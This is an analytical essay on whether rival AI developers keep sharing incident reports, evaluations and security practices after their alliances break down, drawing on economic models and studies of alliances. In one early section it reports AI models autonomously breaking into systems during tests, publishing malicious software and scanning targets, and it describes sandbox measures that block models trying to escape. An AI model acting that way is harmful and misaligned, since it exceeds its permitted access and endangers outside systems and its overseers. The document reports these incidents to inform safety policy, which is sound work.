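# What happens to safety information sharing when AI alliances turn into rivalries

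## What safety information do AI developers share, and when has an alliance become a rivalry?

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude AI models, accusing its competitor of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation but, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify. The dispute raises the question of what happens to the sharing of incident reports, test results and security lessons when AI developers that have worked together become open rivals.

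A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, called frontier models. These companies compete for customers, but they also license one another's technology and sometimes test one another's models, a mix of competition and cooperation known as coopetition. Microsoft, for instance, is a major shareholder in OpenAI and holds a license to its models, yet is free to compete with OpenAI using its own (Sweezy, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, 2026). Rivals also cooperate on safety. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He cited the airline industry as a precedent (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

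### Incident reports, evaluations and security practices

The three kinds of safety information are evaluations, incident reports and security practices, and a competitor could learn something commercially valuable from each. There is a documented case of this for evaluations, but for incident reports and security practices it is inferred from what they contain.

An incident report is an account of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into computer systems on their own. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that Anthropic found one Claude model had got into a production database, another had published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third had scanned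 roughly 9,000 targets. OpenAI's disclosure thus led Anthropic to discover problems of its own. But a rival that reads such a report also learns how good the models are at hacking, how the developer sets up its tests, and which of its customers may be open to offers from another supplier.

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, and both their results and their methods count as safety information. In cross-evaluation, one developer runs its own safety tests on another developer's model, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done at times (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*). Such testing can also produce commercial intelligence. The Decoder reported that before the cut-off of August 2025, OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing as well as on child sexual abuse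 material, self-harm and defamation. Answers about self-harm show whether a rival's safeguards hold, but coding answers show where its product is ahead, and OpenAI was then about to release a new model, GPT-5. A tester with enough access could also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic's commercial terms, quoted in Crouse (2025), *Claude API Controversy*, forbid customers to train competing models without its express approval.

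Security practices are the measures a developer uses to protect and contain its models, and the category includes warnings of threats and flaws. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic strengthened its sandbox, the closed environment in which it tests models, and added a system that detects and immediately blocks a model trying to escape or reaching the internet. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic based the changes partly on evidence that OpenAI had shared. A detailed description of such defenses would also show a competitor, or an attacker if it leaked, how the developer arranges its infrastructure and where the weak points are.

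### Sharing, reporting and responding

Companies and lawmakers often use "information sharing" and "incident reporting" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some safety information, tried to distinguish them in a May 2026 issue brief. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* compares the three activities along four dimensions.

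| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Keeping authorities aware and able to oversee | Containing the damage and repairing it |
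| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and the parties affected |

The Forum uses "incident reporting" to mean a formal notification to a government body, triggered by an event that meets defined criteria and usually required by law. This is much narrower than the ordinary meaning. OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure does not fit neatly into any of the three columns, because it followed an event but was made public.

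The brief's distinctions suggest where a broken partnership would do the most damage, although it does not discuss such breaks. Information sharing is voluntary and reciprocal, and the Forum warns that its value "erodes quickly" if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. A falling-out gives partners new reason to fear competitive disadvantage. A legal duty to report does not depend on goodwill between companies, but the report goes to an authority, and a former partner learns of it only if the authority passes it on. The Forum also observes that companies with established outside relationships respond to incidents better than those that have to build them under pressure. A developer that has broken with a partner may have lost one of these relationships.

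Information about near misses is the most at risk of going unshared when allied developers become rivals. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and it usually falls below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The Forum thinks voluntary channels suit such events better, and it argues that very broad reporting duties would discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty, though the argument may still be right. If lawmakers follow it, no law will require developers that have become rivals to tell anyone about a near miss.

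### How the information travels

AI developers share safety information with each other through six main routes: contracts between two companies, access to models, industry forums, reports to governments, publications, and informal contact between staff.

Contracts can both enable and restrict the sharing of safety information. Anthropic supplies its Mythos model to partner companies for cybersecurity work under its Glasswing program. The partners worried that attackers might target them, so they asked for confidentiality terms before they would share sensitive findings. The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened those terms in May 2026. Partners may now share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, subject to the norms of responsible disclosure. Contracts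 can also cover testing. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to test each other's systems, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Whether any such duty outlasts the partnership depends on how the contract is written. A duty that continues after the contract ends is called a continuing obligation, and the clause that creates it is called a survival clause.

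Access to a model usually means access through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. Testers can use this access to find flaws that the developer has missed or has not mentioned, but the developer can end it without anyone else's agreement.

Several competing AI developers share safety information under common rules through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Its members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*), and the forum announced in February 2026 that they had done so (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also reportedly plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American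 stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

A developer may voluntarily brief a government agency on a new capability or on early results from red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its faults.

Publication reaches everyone, including former partners, so companies that fall out can still read what each other publishes, though publication can be slow. In late July 2026, Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. Irregular regarded the breaches as a single issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reconstructs how the four companies disclosed them separately over seven weeks, with Google last. The episode also points to a route outside the usual six,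 since developers that do not talk to each other may still hire the same tester.

Informal contact between staff is the least documented channel, and how much safety information they share this way is unknown. Even the talks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held as companies had been going on for weeks when Lehane described them.

### What counts as a rupture

A rupture is the point when a partnership ends, loses its exclusivity or turns openly hostile, even if no one terminates a contract. The AI industry has already had at least one case of each main type.

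Contract termination is the clearest sign that an alliance has become a rivalry. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would wind down the contract that lets Cursor, a coding tool, offer OpenAI's models, and it proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. Elon Musk's company SpaceX had just bought Cursor's maker, and the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. This is only OpenAI's account, although it adds that Musk admitted under oath to a breach by xAI, another of his companies.

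Loss of exclusivity is a milder change. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's license to its models and products, which runs through 2032, became non-exclusive in April 2026. The two companies remain partners.

Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. Two months earlier, it had cut off most of the Claude access of Windsurf, a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan cited limited computing power, but added that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", The Decoder reported. Windsurf and Cursor, another coding tool, both ran into trouble because of their actual or expected buyers, though neither was accused of misconduct.

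Staff can also leave to found a competitor, as Dario and Daniela Amodei and other OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021. After such a split, the two companies may have no agreement that could keep them sharing safety information.

Finally, rivals may feud in public. In early 2026 OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon after Anthropic failed to reach one. In a staff memo that later leaked, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest". Goldman asked how much cooperation on safety to expect from companies whose leaders spoke of each other like this, but gave no example of the feud stopping an exchange of safety information.

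The types overlap. For example, Reuters reporters Shah and Kalia covered the end of the Cursor contract as an escalation of the feud between OpenAI and Musk. The types also threaten different routes. Withdrawing access can end outside testing within a day without affecting a forum. A feud may make people reluctant to use formal agreements, even if all of them remain in force. Some evidence from AI suggests that a break on one route need not close the others. In May 2026, nine months after the access cut-off and about two months after the memo leaked, the Frontier Model Forum still listed both Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies taking part in its sharing arrangement, though the list does not show how much either company was telling the other.

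A rupture requires an earlier partnership, so competition alone does not count as one. Two developers that have always been rivals know little about each other beyond what they publish, and neither has relied on the other. Former partners differ on both counts, which can make sharing safety information easier in some ways and harder in others.

AI developers that go from allies to rivals still hold each other's secrets. Microsoft, for example, can compete with OpenAI while keeping a license to its technology. Such a company could probably learn more from a short incident report than an outsider could, which gives the sender a reason to write less. It could also make better use of a warning, because it knows the system involved.

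Staff at former partners also know each other. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future, more powerful AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. People with such a history know whom to call when something goes wrong, even after the companies' contract ends. But a company that has lost staff to a rival may watch those conversations more closely.

They may also hold grievances. OpenAI's stated reason for leaving Cursor was the past conduct of its new owner's companies, not any misuse by Cursor. A developer that expects bad faith may see a rival's safety warning as a tactic, or assume that the rival will use a candid report against it. Such resentment does not rule out cooperation, at least between OpenAI and Anthropic, which were in talks on safety about half a year after Amodei's memo.

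## Why would competitors share safety information, and what does a rupture change?

A developer may give a competitor safety information because it expects useful information in return, or because it fears that an accident at the competitor would hurt it too. A rupture weakens the first motive more than the second. Economic theory therefore suggests that, after a rupture, developers are most likely to keep sharing the warnings that protect themselves. Economists developed the theory for computer security and industrial know-how, so applying it to AI developers is an inference.

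### A worked example

Suppose two AI developers, or labs, decide each period whether to share safety information. A lab gains b from its rival's information. It loses c when it shares its own, counting staff time, embarrassment and any commercial advantage the rival takes from it. But it also gains s from sharing, because its warning may prevent an accident at the rival that would have hurt both. The lab gives the next period a weight of d relative to the present one, from 0 to 1. This weight is low if the lab is impatient or doubts that the exchange will last.

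When both labs share, each gains b − c + s per period. A lab that withholds its information while its rival shares gains b in that period. Assume that a defection like this ends all sharing, so the lab gains nothing afterwards. Sharing forever is worth

(b − c + s) + d(b − c + s) + d²(b − c + s) + … = (b − c + s)/(1 − d).

Sharing lasts if this is at least b, the one-time gain from defecting. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives b − c + s ≥ b − db. This simplifies to db ≥ c − s, or

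d ≥ (c − s)/b.

The right-hand side is the threshold d must reach. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) uses a game with the same structure to study companies that tell each other about security breaches. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by withholding information no matter what the other does, but both do better if both share than if both withhold.

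The numbers in this table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Situation | b | c | s | Threshold | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Sharing lasts |
| After a rupture | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Sharing stops |
| After a rupture, with a use restriction | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Sharing resumes |

The rupture raises c because the rival now has more reason to exploit what it learns, and it lowers d because both labs expect the exchange to end sooner. A use restriction, like those the Frontier Model Forum has adopted, allows the recipient to use shared information only for stated safety purposes. It brings c back down if the sender believes the recipient will obey it.

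In this example, neither change would end sharing by itself. If c rose to 9 but d stayed at 0.9, d would still be above the threshold of 0.8. If d fell to 0.6 but c stayed at 4, d would be well above the threshold of 0.3. After the rupture, sharing collapses even though both labs would still benefit from it. Each would gain 2 per period by continuing, but those gains total only 5, compared with 10 from a single defection. With d at 0.6, any measure that lowers c to 7 is enough to sustain sharing, so the use restriction does not have to restore the old partnership.

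When s is at least c, the threshold is zero or less. The lab then shares even with an enemy, because it gains at least as much from sharing the warning as it loses.

The calculation assumes that nobody knows when the exchange will end. If both labs know the final date, neither loses anything by withholding information in the last period. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to share in the period before, and so on back to the present. The model therefore predicts that sharing will stop when the labs learn the end date, which may be months before the contract expires. A continuing obligation would help by removing the end date.

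### Free-riding

The best-known economic model of security sharing is more pessimistic. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that each choose how much to spend on preventing breaches of their own systems and how much of their security knowledge to share. Sharing lowers the other company's chance of a breach. The assumptions are quite favorable to sharing, since it has no direct cost and neither company profits when the other is breached.

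Even so, the only equilibrium is for both companies to share nothing. A company that receives more knowledge free-rides on the other's effort by spending less on its own security. It then has less to pass back, which leaves the giver worse off for sharing.

If an outside body could enforce sharing at no cost, both companies would benefit because their combined security spending and expected losses would fall, but they would not necessarily be safer. In one of the paper's examples, a company that stands to lose 100 from a breach cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once its partner shares, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. Likewise, an AI lab that could count on a rival's evaluations might run fewer of its own.

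Some evidence suggests that companies did withhold information. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% said it notified one of the industry centers that the US government had encouraged companies to set up to receive such reports.

The companies in this model choose how much to share only once, so neither can punish the other later for holding back. In the worked example, the labs keep sharing because they fear losing future information. As a rupture pushes d toward zero, their situation becomes more like the one Gordon and colleagues describe.

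### When rivals do share

Competition can encourage sharing. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found that companies may share more when their products are closer substitutes. In their model, two companies choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then set prices. Sharing is risky because a leak could frighten customers away. But customers have more confidence in a company when they know its competitor is helping it prevent breaches. So when company A shares, demand for B's product rises and B can charge more, which lets A charge more as well. Being able to charge more matters most where price competition is fiercest.

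The result depends on customers' confidence spreading from one company to the other. If company A's sharing instead reduced demand for company B's product, neither would share anything. Sharing also becomes less attractive if it lowers B's cost of serving each customer, because B can then cut its prices.

AI customers may not behave as the model assumes, and they seem less likely to do so after a public feud. A customer who has heard one lab call another's safety work theater will probably take little comfort from the two exchanging information. So Gal-Or and Ghose's result is a better reason to expect sharing between ordinary competitors than between former partners who attack each other in public.

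Engineers in some industries have traded secrets with competitors for years. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at eleven American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. Ten of the companies routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Some trained a competitor's workers for free. The managers expected something in return. People at one mill, Chaparral, said, "If they don't let us in we won't let them in." The eleventh company, Quanex, said it had nothing to learn from the others.

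Von Hippel explains this with a simple condition. Say that a piece of know-how is worth R to a company whose rival also has it, and R + ΔR to a company whose rival does not. Two companies that each start with a different piece have R + ΔR apiece. If they trade, each has two pieces worth R, or 2R. Both therefore gain from trading when R is greater than ΔR, that is, when keeping one piece exclusive adds less value than gaining a second. He argues that most know-how meets this condition because a competent engineer could work it out again with enough time and money.

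Von Hippel's closest example to a rupture comes from aerospace. In interviews, engineers at competing companies told him and his students that they normally exchanged know-how freely, stopped when a competition for a major government contract approached, and resumed after the award. With the deadline near, a rival had no time to develop the know-how itself, so keeping it exclusive was briefly worth much more. This suggests that sharing can recover once the stakes fall. But von Hippel calls the evidence anecdotal, and the companies had competed for a contract without falling out.

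An exchange between competitors can also sustain itself if each contribution builds on the last. In the economist Jeremy Stein's 2008 model, two competitors take turns coming up with ideas, and a player who conceals an idea ends the exchange. *When Goliath Shares with David* (Ganglmair and Holcomb, 2026) gives the condition for continuing as pβ ≥ θ, where p is the chance that the next player has a new idea, β measures how well later ideas hold their value, and θ is the intensity of competition. Safety work is sometimes like this, because a lab that describes a flaw may get a fix in return. A rupture raises θ, and the exchange stops once θ exceeds pβ.

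Ganglmair and Holcomb tested a version of the model in a laboratory, giving the first player a head start in ideas. When the head start exceeded a threshold that the model predicts, the share of first players who opened the exchange fell from 94.7% to 64.4%. Once an exchange was under way, however, the size of the head start did not predict who would stop sharing. Whether players expected the other to reciprocate mattered most. If AI labs behave similarly, keeping a small channel open through a rupture is easier than restarting one later. But the players were not companies with a past quarrel, and a quarrel could also make it difficult to keep sharing.

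The possibility of a rupture can also reduce sharing while the partners are still on good terms. *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2020) describes how Nypro, a plastics molder, worked with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, on molds for disposable contact lenses. Nypro's managers resisted merging the two engineering teams because they worried that Vistakon would use what it learned to develop an alternative technology or to bargain harder over future supplies. A company deciding whether to share therefore has to consider what its partner could do with the information if it left. The paper concludes that the stronger partner can encourage sharing by limiting its own ability to exploit what it learns, for example with internal barriers between teams. Restricting how partners may use safety information serves the same purpose.

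### Shared reputation

The benefit s is largest when an accident at one lab would damage all the labs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous respondent who expected developers to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" and the public and regulatory backlash that would follow. Three Mile Island was the American nuclear plant whose 1979 accident hurt the standing of the whole industry. The respondent suggested that developers could form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it. Gordon and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which would charge each member of a sharing group for the other members' losses. Both schemes would raise s because a rival's accident would cost the other members money.

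Shared reputation is a weaker motive if the public can tell the labs apart. A small failure at one lab may send its customers to another, while a catastrophe is more likely to bring new laws for every lab. So s is probably large for severe accidents and small, or negative, for minor ones. It may also shrink after a rupture, when each lab tries to persuade customers and regulators that it is the responsible one.

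Recent models of the AI race give another reason for caution. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, but labs that advance sooner are more likely to win a commercial prize. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for much of the difference in risk. Removing it first closes over 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe if that probability is 75% at full speed, and 69% of the gap if it is 25%. These figures describe an illustrative scenario, and the model is about speed, not information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) likewise finds conditions under which two companies race indefinitely even though a disaster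 would permanently end both their profits. A common danger can therefore make s positive but still smaller than c.

### Predictions for incident reports, evaluations and security practices

These predictions are inferences from the worked example. They depend on rough judgments about c and s for each kind of information.

A lab is most likely to keep sending incident reports about severe events that could recur at its rival. These warnings have a high s and can be short. Details of the test set-up or the customers affected add to c but do little to prevent the next accident, so the model predicts shorter reports after a rupture. Reports of near misses are more likely to stop, because the rival usually has no way of knowing that a near miss happened and so wouldn't notice a missing report.

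After a rupture, labs should be more willing to share evaluation methods than results. A good test for a dangerous capability could help a rival avoid a disaster while revealing little about the sender's products, whereas results reveal more. Cross-evaluation also gives a rival access to the lab's model, which creates a risk of distillation, so it should be among the first exchanges to stop. But a lab notices at once when its rival closes access and can respond in kind, so a reciprocal agreement on access is easier to enforce than a promise to report near misses.

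Rival labs should often keep warning each other about attackers who threaten them both. Such a warning has a low c, and it helps the sender if an AI model stolen from the rival could be used against anyone. A full description of a lab's defenses has a much higher c, so the model predicts that labs will stop sharing these descriptions early.

### What the model leaves out

Liability adds to c even between allies, because a candid report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Gal-Or and Ghose mention companies' fear of liability for information shared in good faith. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a related concern within AI labs that working with competitors may attract antitrust scrutiny. With these costs included, the model would predict less sharing both before and after a rupture. A use restriction would not remove them, since it binds the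 recipient and not a court. But liability could also encourage warnings if a court might blame a lab for keeping quiet about a danger it knew of.

Spite would make sharing more fragile. Gordon and colleagues set aside any gain from a rival's misfortune, but Naghizadeh and Liu note that a company may conceal a defense, hoping that an attack on its competitor will bring it customers. If a lab values its rival's accident at 3, whether out of spite or because it hopes to gain customers, s falls from 1 to −2. In the case with a use restriction, the threshold then rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and sharing stops again. A sufficiently bitter lab might withhold a warning even when sharing it would protect the lab itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a milder form of the problem, an unwarranted focus on relative instead of absolute gains, and recommends correcting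 it.

Doubts about whether information is true reduce b. If a lab thinks only half of its rival's reports are reliable, b falls from 10 to 5, and the threshold with a use restriction rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The sender's benefit also falls, because a warning can't prevent harm if the rival doesn't believe it.

Withholding can also go unnoticed. Suppose a lab detects its rival's silence with probability a in each period and never raises a false alarm. The threshold then becomes k/(ab + (1 − a)k), where k = c − s. With the use restriction in place, k is 4. If the lab detects silence a quarter of the time, the threshold is about 0.73, so sharing stops. If it detects silence half the time, the threshold is about 0.57, and sharing barely continues.

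An outside monitor could therefore help sustain sharing. Naghizadeh and Liu show that sufficiently patient companies can sustain nearly full disclosure if a monitor publishes ratings of their honesty, even if the ratings are sometimes wrong. They can also sustain disclosure without a monitor if they have a platform on which to compare their suspicions. Both results require patience, which a rupture reduces. Companies must also trust whoever handles their information. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that the security company Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting center, in January 2003, claiming that CERT had passed the company's reports of software flaws to third parties, including potential competitors.

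The model treats each lab as a single decision-maker, but people often share on their own initiative. In von Hippel's steel mills, individual engineers decided what to trade, within general guidelines. At one mill, the sales department was furious that engineers had given away a rolling technique that earned an extra $140 per ton. Engineers may help a colleague elsewhere partly to improve their own job prospects, though von Hippel points out that nobody wants to hire someone who betrays vital secrets. Friendships could keep low-stakes information moving beyond the point where the model predicts it will stop. Loyalty to an employer could discourage sharing, particularly if staff took the rupture personally. Gordon and colleagues call informal sharing "unpredictable and ephemeral", so it may not be available when a lab needs it.

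Finally, there are more than two leading AI labs. Suppose a third lab joins, each lab's information is worth 10 to each of the others, and one defection still ends all sharing. A lab now risks losing 20 per period instead of 10. After the rupture, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and sharing continues even without a use restriction. Two labs that would not share with each other alone might therefore do so as members of a larger forum.

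This advantage shrinks if the labs' reports overlap, as Naghizadeh and Liu allow in one version of their model, or if c grows because more recipients mean more chances of a leak. Ending all sharing also punishes labs that did nothing wrong, so those labs may prefer to overlook a defection. They could exclude only the defector, but it would then have no return to lose and would warn the others only when s was at least c.

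## What do studies of broken alliances find about knowledge flows between former partners?

Life-science companies seem to keep learning from a former partner after an alliance ends early, even though they innovate less. This looks more hopeful than the incentive model, in which a rupture can end sharing altogether. But researchers have mostly measured what companies learn from each other rather than what they choose to share. None of their studies covers AI developers or safety information, so applying the results to AI is an inference from other industries.

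There is also more evidence on why alliances end than on what happens afterwards. *Strategic alliances and knowledge flows* (2014) notes that most studies of how long alliances last try to explain the length of the contract, and few look at how the companies perform after the alliance ends.

### Why alliances between competitors end

Park and Russo's *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (1996) found that joint ventures in the electronics industry were significantly more likely to fail if their parent companies also competed with each other outside the venture. A joint venture is a business that two or more companies set up and own together. Park and Russo used event history analysis, which estimates how a given factor changes a venture's risk of failing at each point in its life.

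A shared culture does not seem to protect partners from this. In *The effect of national culture, organizational complementarity, and economic motivation*, Park and Ungson (1997) applied the same method to 186 joint ventures. Cultural distance had no general effect on whether a venture broke up, and ventures between American and Japanese companies outlasted those between two American ones. So the similarities between OpenAI and Anthropic are no reason to expect their cooperation to last.

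An alliance can also end because one partner has learned what it wanted from the other. Hamel (1991) described some international alliances as learning races, in which each company tries to absorb the other's skills first. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998) explained these races by distinguishing common benefits, which both partners get from their joint work, from private benefits, which one company gets by applying what it has learned to its own business. A company that has learned enough can leave and keep the private benefits, while its slower partner still needs the alliance.

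An AI developer could win such a race by copying a partner's evaluation methods and then withdrawing. In the incentive model, this would lower b, the value of the partner's future information. But b would probably not fall to zero, because each new AI model has new flaws and makes some old tests obsolete.

The hostility partners feel toward each other may matter more than how much their markets overlap. In *Innovation alliances*, Bouncken, Fredrich and colleagues (2019) surveyed managers at trade fairs in Germany, many of whom worked in electronics, medical devices and services, and followed up a year later. They collected 2,060 questionnaires in the first round and were able to follow 347 alliances. Managers rated how closely they competed with their partner, how expert the partner was, and how novel the alliance's innovations were. The researchers measured market overlap from the companies'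 sales.

Both kinds of competition changed how much a partner's expertise helped a company innovate, but neither affected innovation directly. When managers saw the partner as a close competitor, its expertise helped less and could even reduce innovation (an interaction coefficient of −0.35). When the two companies sold in the same markets, expertise helped more (+0.19). The two measures of competition were only weakly correlated (0.2 to 0.26), so many companies with overlapping markets did not regard each other as close rivals.

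This is relevant to AI because a rupture can suddenly change how companies see each other without changing how much their markets overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic sold similar products before and after their leaders' public quarrel in early 2026. If the survey result carries over, the quarrel would do more than their similar products to stop them from benefiting from each other's expertise. The evidence is modest, though, because only one manager, from one side, rated each alliance.

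In *When the social structure overshadows competitive incentives*, Polidoro, Ahuja and Mitchell (2011) examined unplanned break-ups of joint ventures in the global chemical industry. Having other partners in common helped ventures survive, but a central position in the industry's network of alliances did not. Perhaps companies behave better when a shared partner they depend on would hear of any misconduct. AI developers have some connections of this kind, including the Frontier Model Forum and outside testers such as Irregular, but these are much looser than joint ventures.

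### How partners protect themselves beforehand

Oxley and Sampson (2004) found that partners in international R&D alliances narrowed the scope of their cooperation when they competed directly, for example by doing research together but keeping manufacturing and marketing separate. Two AI developers could similarly let each other test their models for dangerous behavior but not coding ability. A narrow agreement gives each side less to exploit after a break, but the partners also share less safety information from the start, so studying only the break would miss part of the loss.

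Companies also plan for the end of an alliance when they write the contract. The University of Groningen's *Can't we just get along?* describes clauses in biopharmaceutical alliances that set out how and why the partnership may end. Holgersson and colleagues point to license agreements that secure access to a technology's future improvements after joint work stops. Without such an agreement, a former partner may develop improvements and lock the other company out of later versions of a technology both helped create.

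Companies sometimes keep the jointly developed part of a product in a separate module, so that they can replace it without rebuilding everything else if the alliance ends. Holgersson and colleagues have also seen startups spend scarce money developing their own substitute for a technology they license, in case the owner restricts access. An AI developer that relies on a rival's safety tests could similarly keep its own versions.

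A company that pays its partner royalties on each sale saves money if it can replace the partner's technology, so it has an incentive to learn quickly and leave the alliance. An up-front fee removes this incentive, but a supplier that has already been paid has less reason to keep helping.

*Formalization, communication quality, and opportunistic behavior in R&D alliances between competitors* warns managers that making an alliance's rules too formal and detailed encourages opportunism. Open communication reduces this effect, and the paper advises combining it with some "healthy distrust". A contract between AI developers may therefore work less well if it replaces conversations between their safety teams instead of supporting them.

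### What companies learn after an early break

The most direct evidence on knowledge flows after an alliance ends comes from *Does separation hurt?* (Hohberger, Kruger and Almeida, 2020), which compared life sciences R&D alliances that ended prematurely with similar ones that did not. The study covered 13 years, according to a summary by Esade, the business school where Hohberger and Kruger worked.

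Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how two groups change over time. In an invented example, companies that lost an alliance went from 10 patents a year to 8, while matched companies went from 10 to 11. The estimated effect of the break would be −3 patents a year, assuming the first group would also have gained one without the break.

Hohberger and colleagues found that ending an alliance reduced companies' innovation and made it less technologically diverse. According to Esade, the decline accelerated over time, and there was no sign that falling innovation had caused the break-ups. Yet the companies did not acquire noticeably less knowledge from their former partners.

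A slow decline could explain why Bouncken and colleagues found no significant effect from an alliance ending before their second survey. They waited only a year, and they asked about the innovations of one alliance, not a company's whole output.

The two accounts of Hohberger and colleagues' study also differ on another result. Esade says that companies acquired more external knowledge after a break-up, which is paradoxical because they also innovated less. According to the paper's abstract, however, knowledge acquisition became "less externally oriented". Esade repeats its claim several times and calls the result contrary to expectations, so the difference is not due to a single misprint. Both statements could be true if one described the amount of external knowledge and the other its share of all knowledge acquired, but neither text makes this distinction.

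The abstract deserves more weight because it is part of the published paper. If the abstract is right, there is little paradox, because a company that loses a partner turns inward, draws on a narrower range of ideas and innovates less. If Esade's version is right, the company may be searching widely for a replacement. Knowledge from unfamiliar sources could take years to produce results, and it might never be as useful as knowledge from a partner whose staff could explain it.

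Both accounts agree that learning from the former partner did not fall noticeably, which is the result relevant to safety information. Esade suggests this is because friendships between employees survive the end of the contract, and because a company knows its former partner's work well and can keep watching it. It compares this to a job change, after which employees stay in touch with old colleagues and their former employer pays more attention to what they do next.

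Timing is another possible explanation. Researchers usually trace knowledge flows by counting how often one company's patents cite another's. A patent filed two years after a break-up may rest on work the partners did together, so the data can show a flow that has already stopped.

Another possibility is that learning fell by too little for the study to detect. Esade itself calls the result a "non-finding" and says that companies probably learn less from a former partner than before.

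These explanations have different implications for AI. If knowledge passes through friendships, warnings about dangerous flaws might too. If companies learn by watching each other, a developer will learn what its former partner publishes but not about incidents the partner keeps quiet. If the result only reflects a delay, a developer that seems well informed just after a rupture may know much less a few years later.

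Esade advises managers to limit this "leakage" to former partners. An AI developer that followed the advice might tell its staff to stop talking to their counterparts, which would also close an informal route for safety warnings.

Hohberger and colleagues found that the effects of ending an alliance varied with features of the company, particularly its other alliances, while the conditions of the broken alliance made little difference. This suggests looking at all of an AI developer's outside relationships before judging how much one rupture has harmed it.

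### The people and technology that still connect former partners

In a conceptual paper that draws on earlier research and a few cases, Holgersson and colleagues explain why a break is rarely complete. They argue that joint innovation connects companies, individuals and technologies, and that ending the agreement between the companies may leave the other connections in place.

In one anonymous case, two pharmaceutical companies ended a collaboration and told their scientists to stop working together, but the scientists carried on informally. The case shows that staff can keep exchanging knowledge against their employers' wishes, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether these scientists shared anything sensitive.

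In another case, a dispute did stop knowledge from flowing. An independent inventor had worked with a chemical engineering firm on a process for making chips, and the firm had sold pilot plants to a few customers. The inventor and the firm then fell out over rights, pay and what he saw as a lack of appreciation. The customers still needed his knowledge to get the plants working, and he was willing to help them as a consultant, but the dispute prevented it. This is close to a safety problem, because people who depended on the technology lost access to the person who understood it best.

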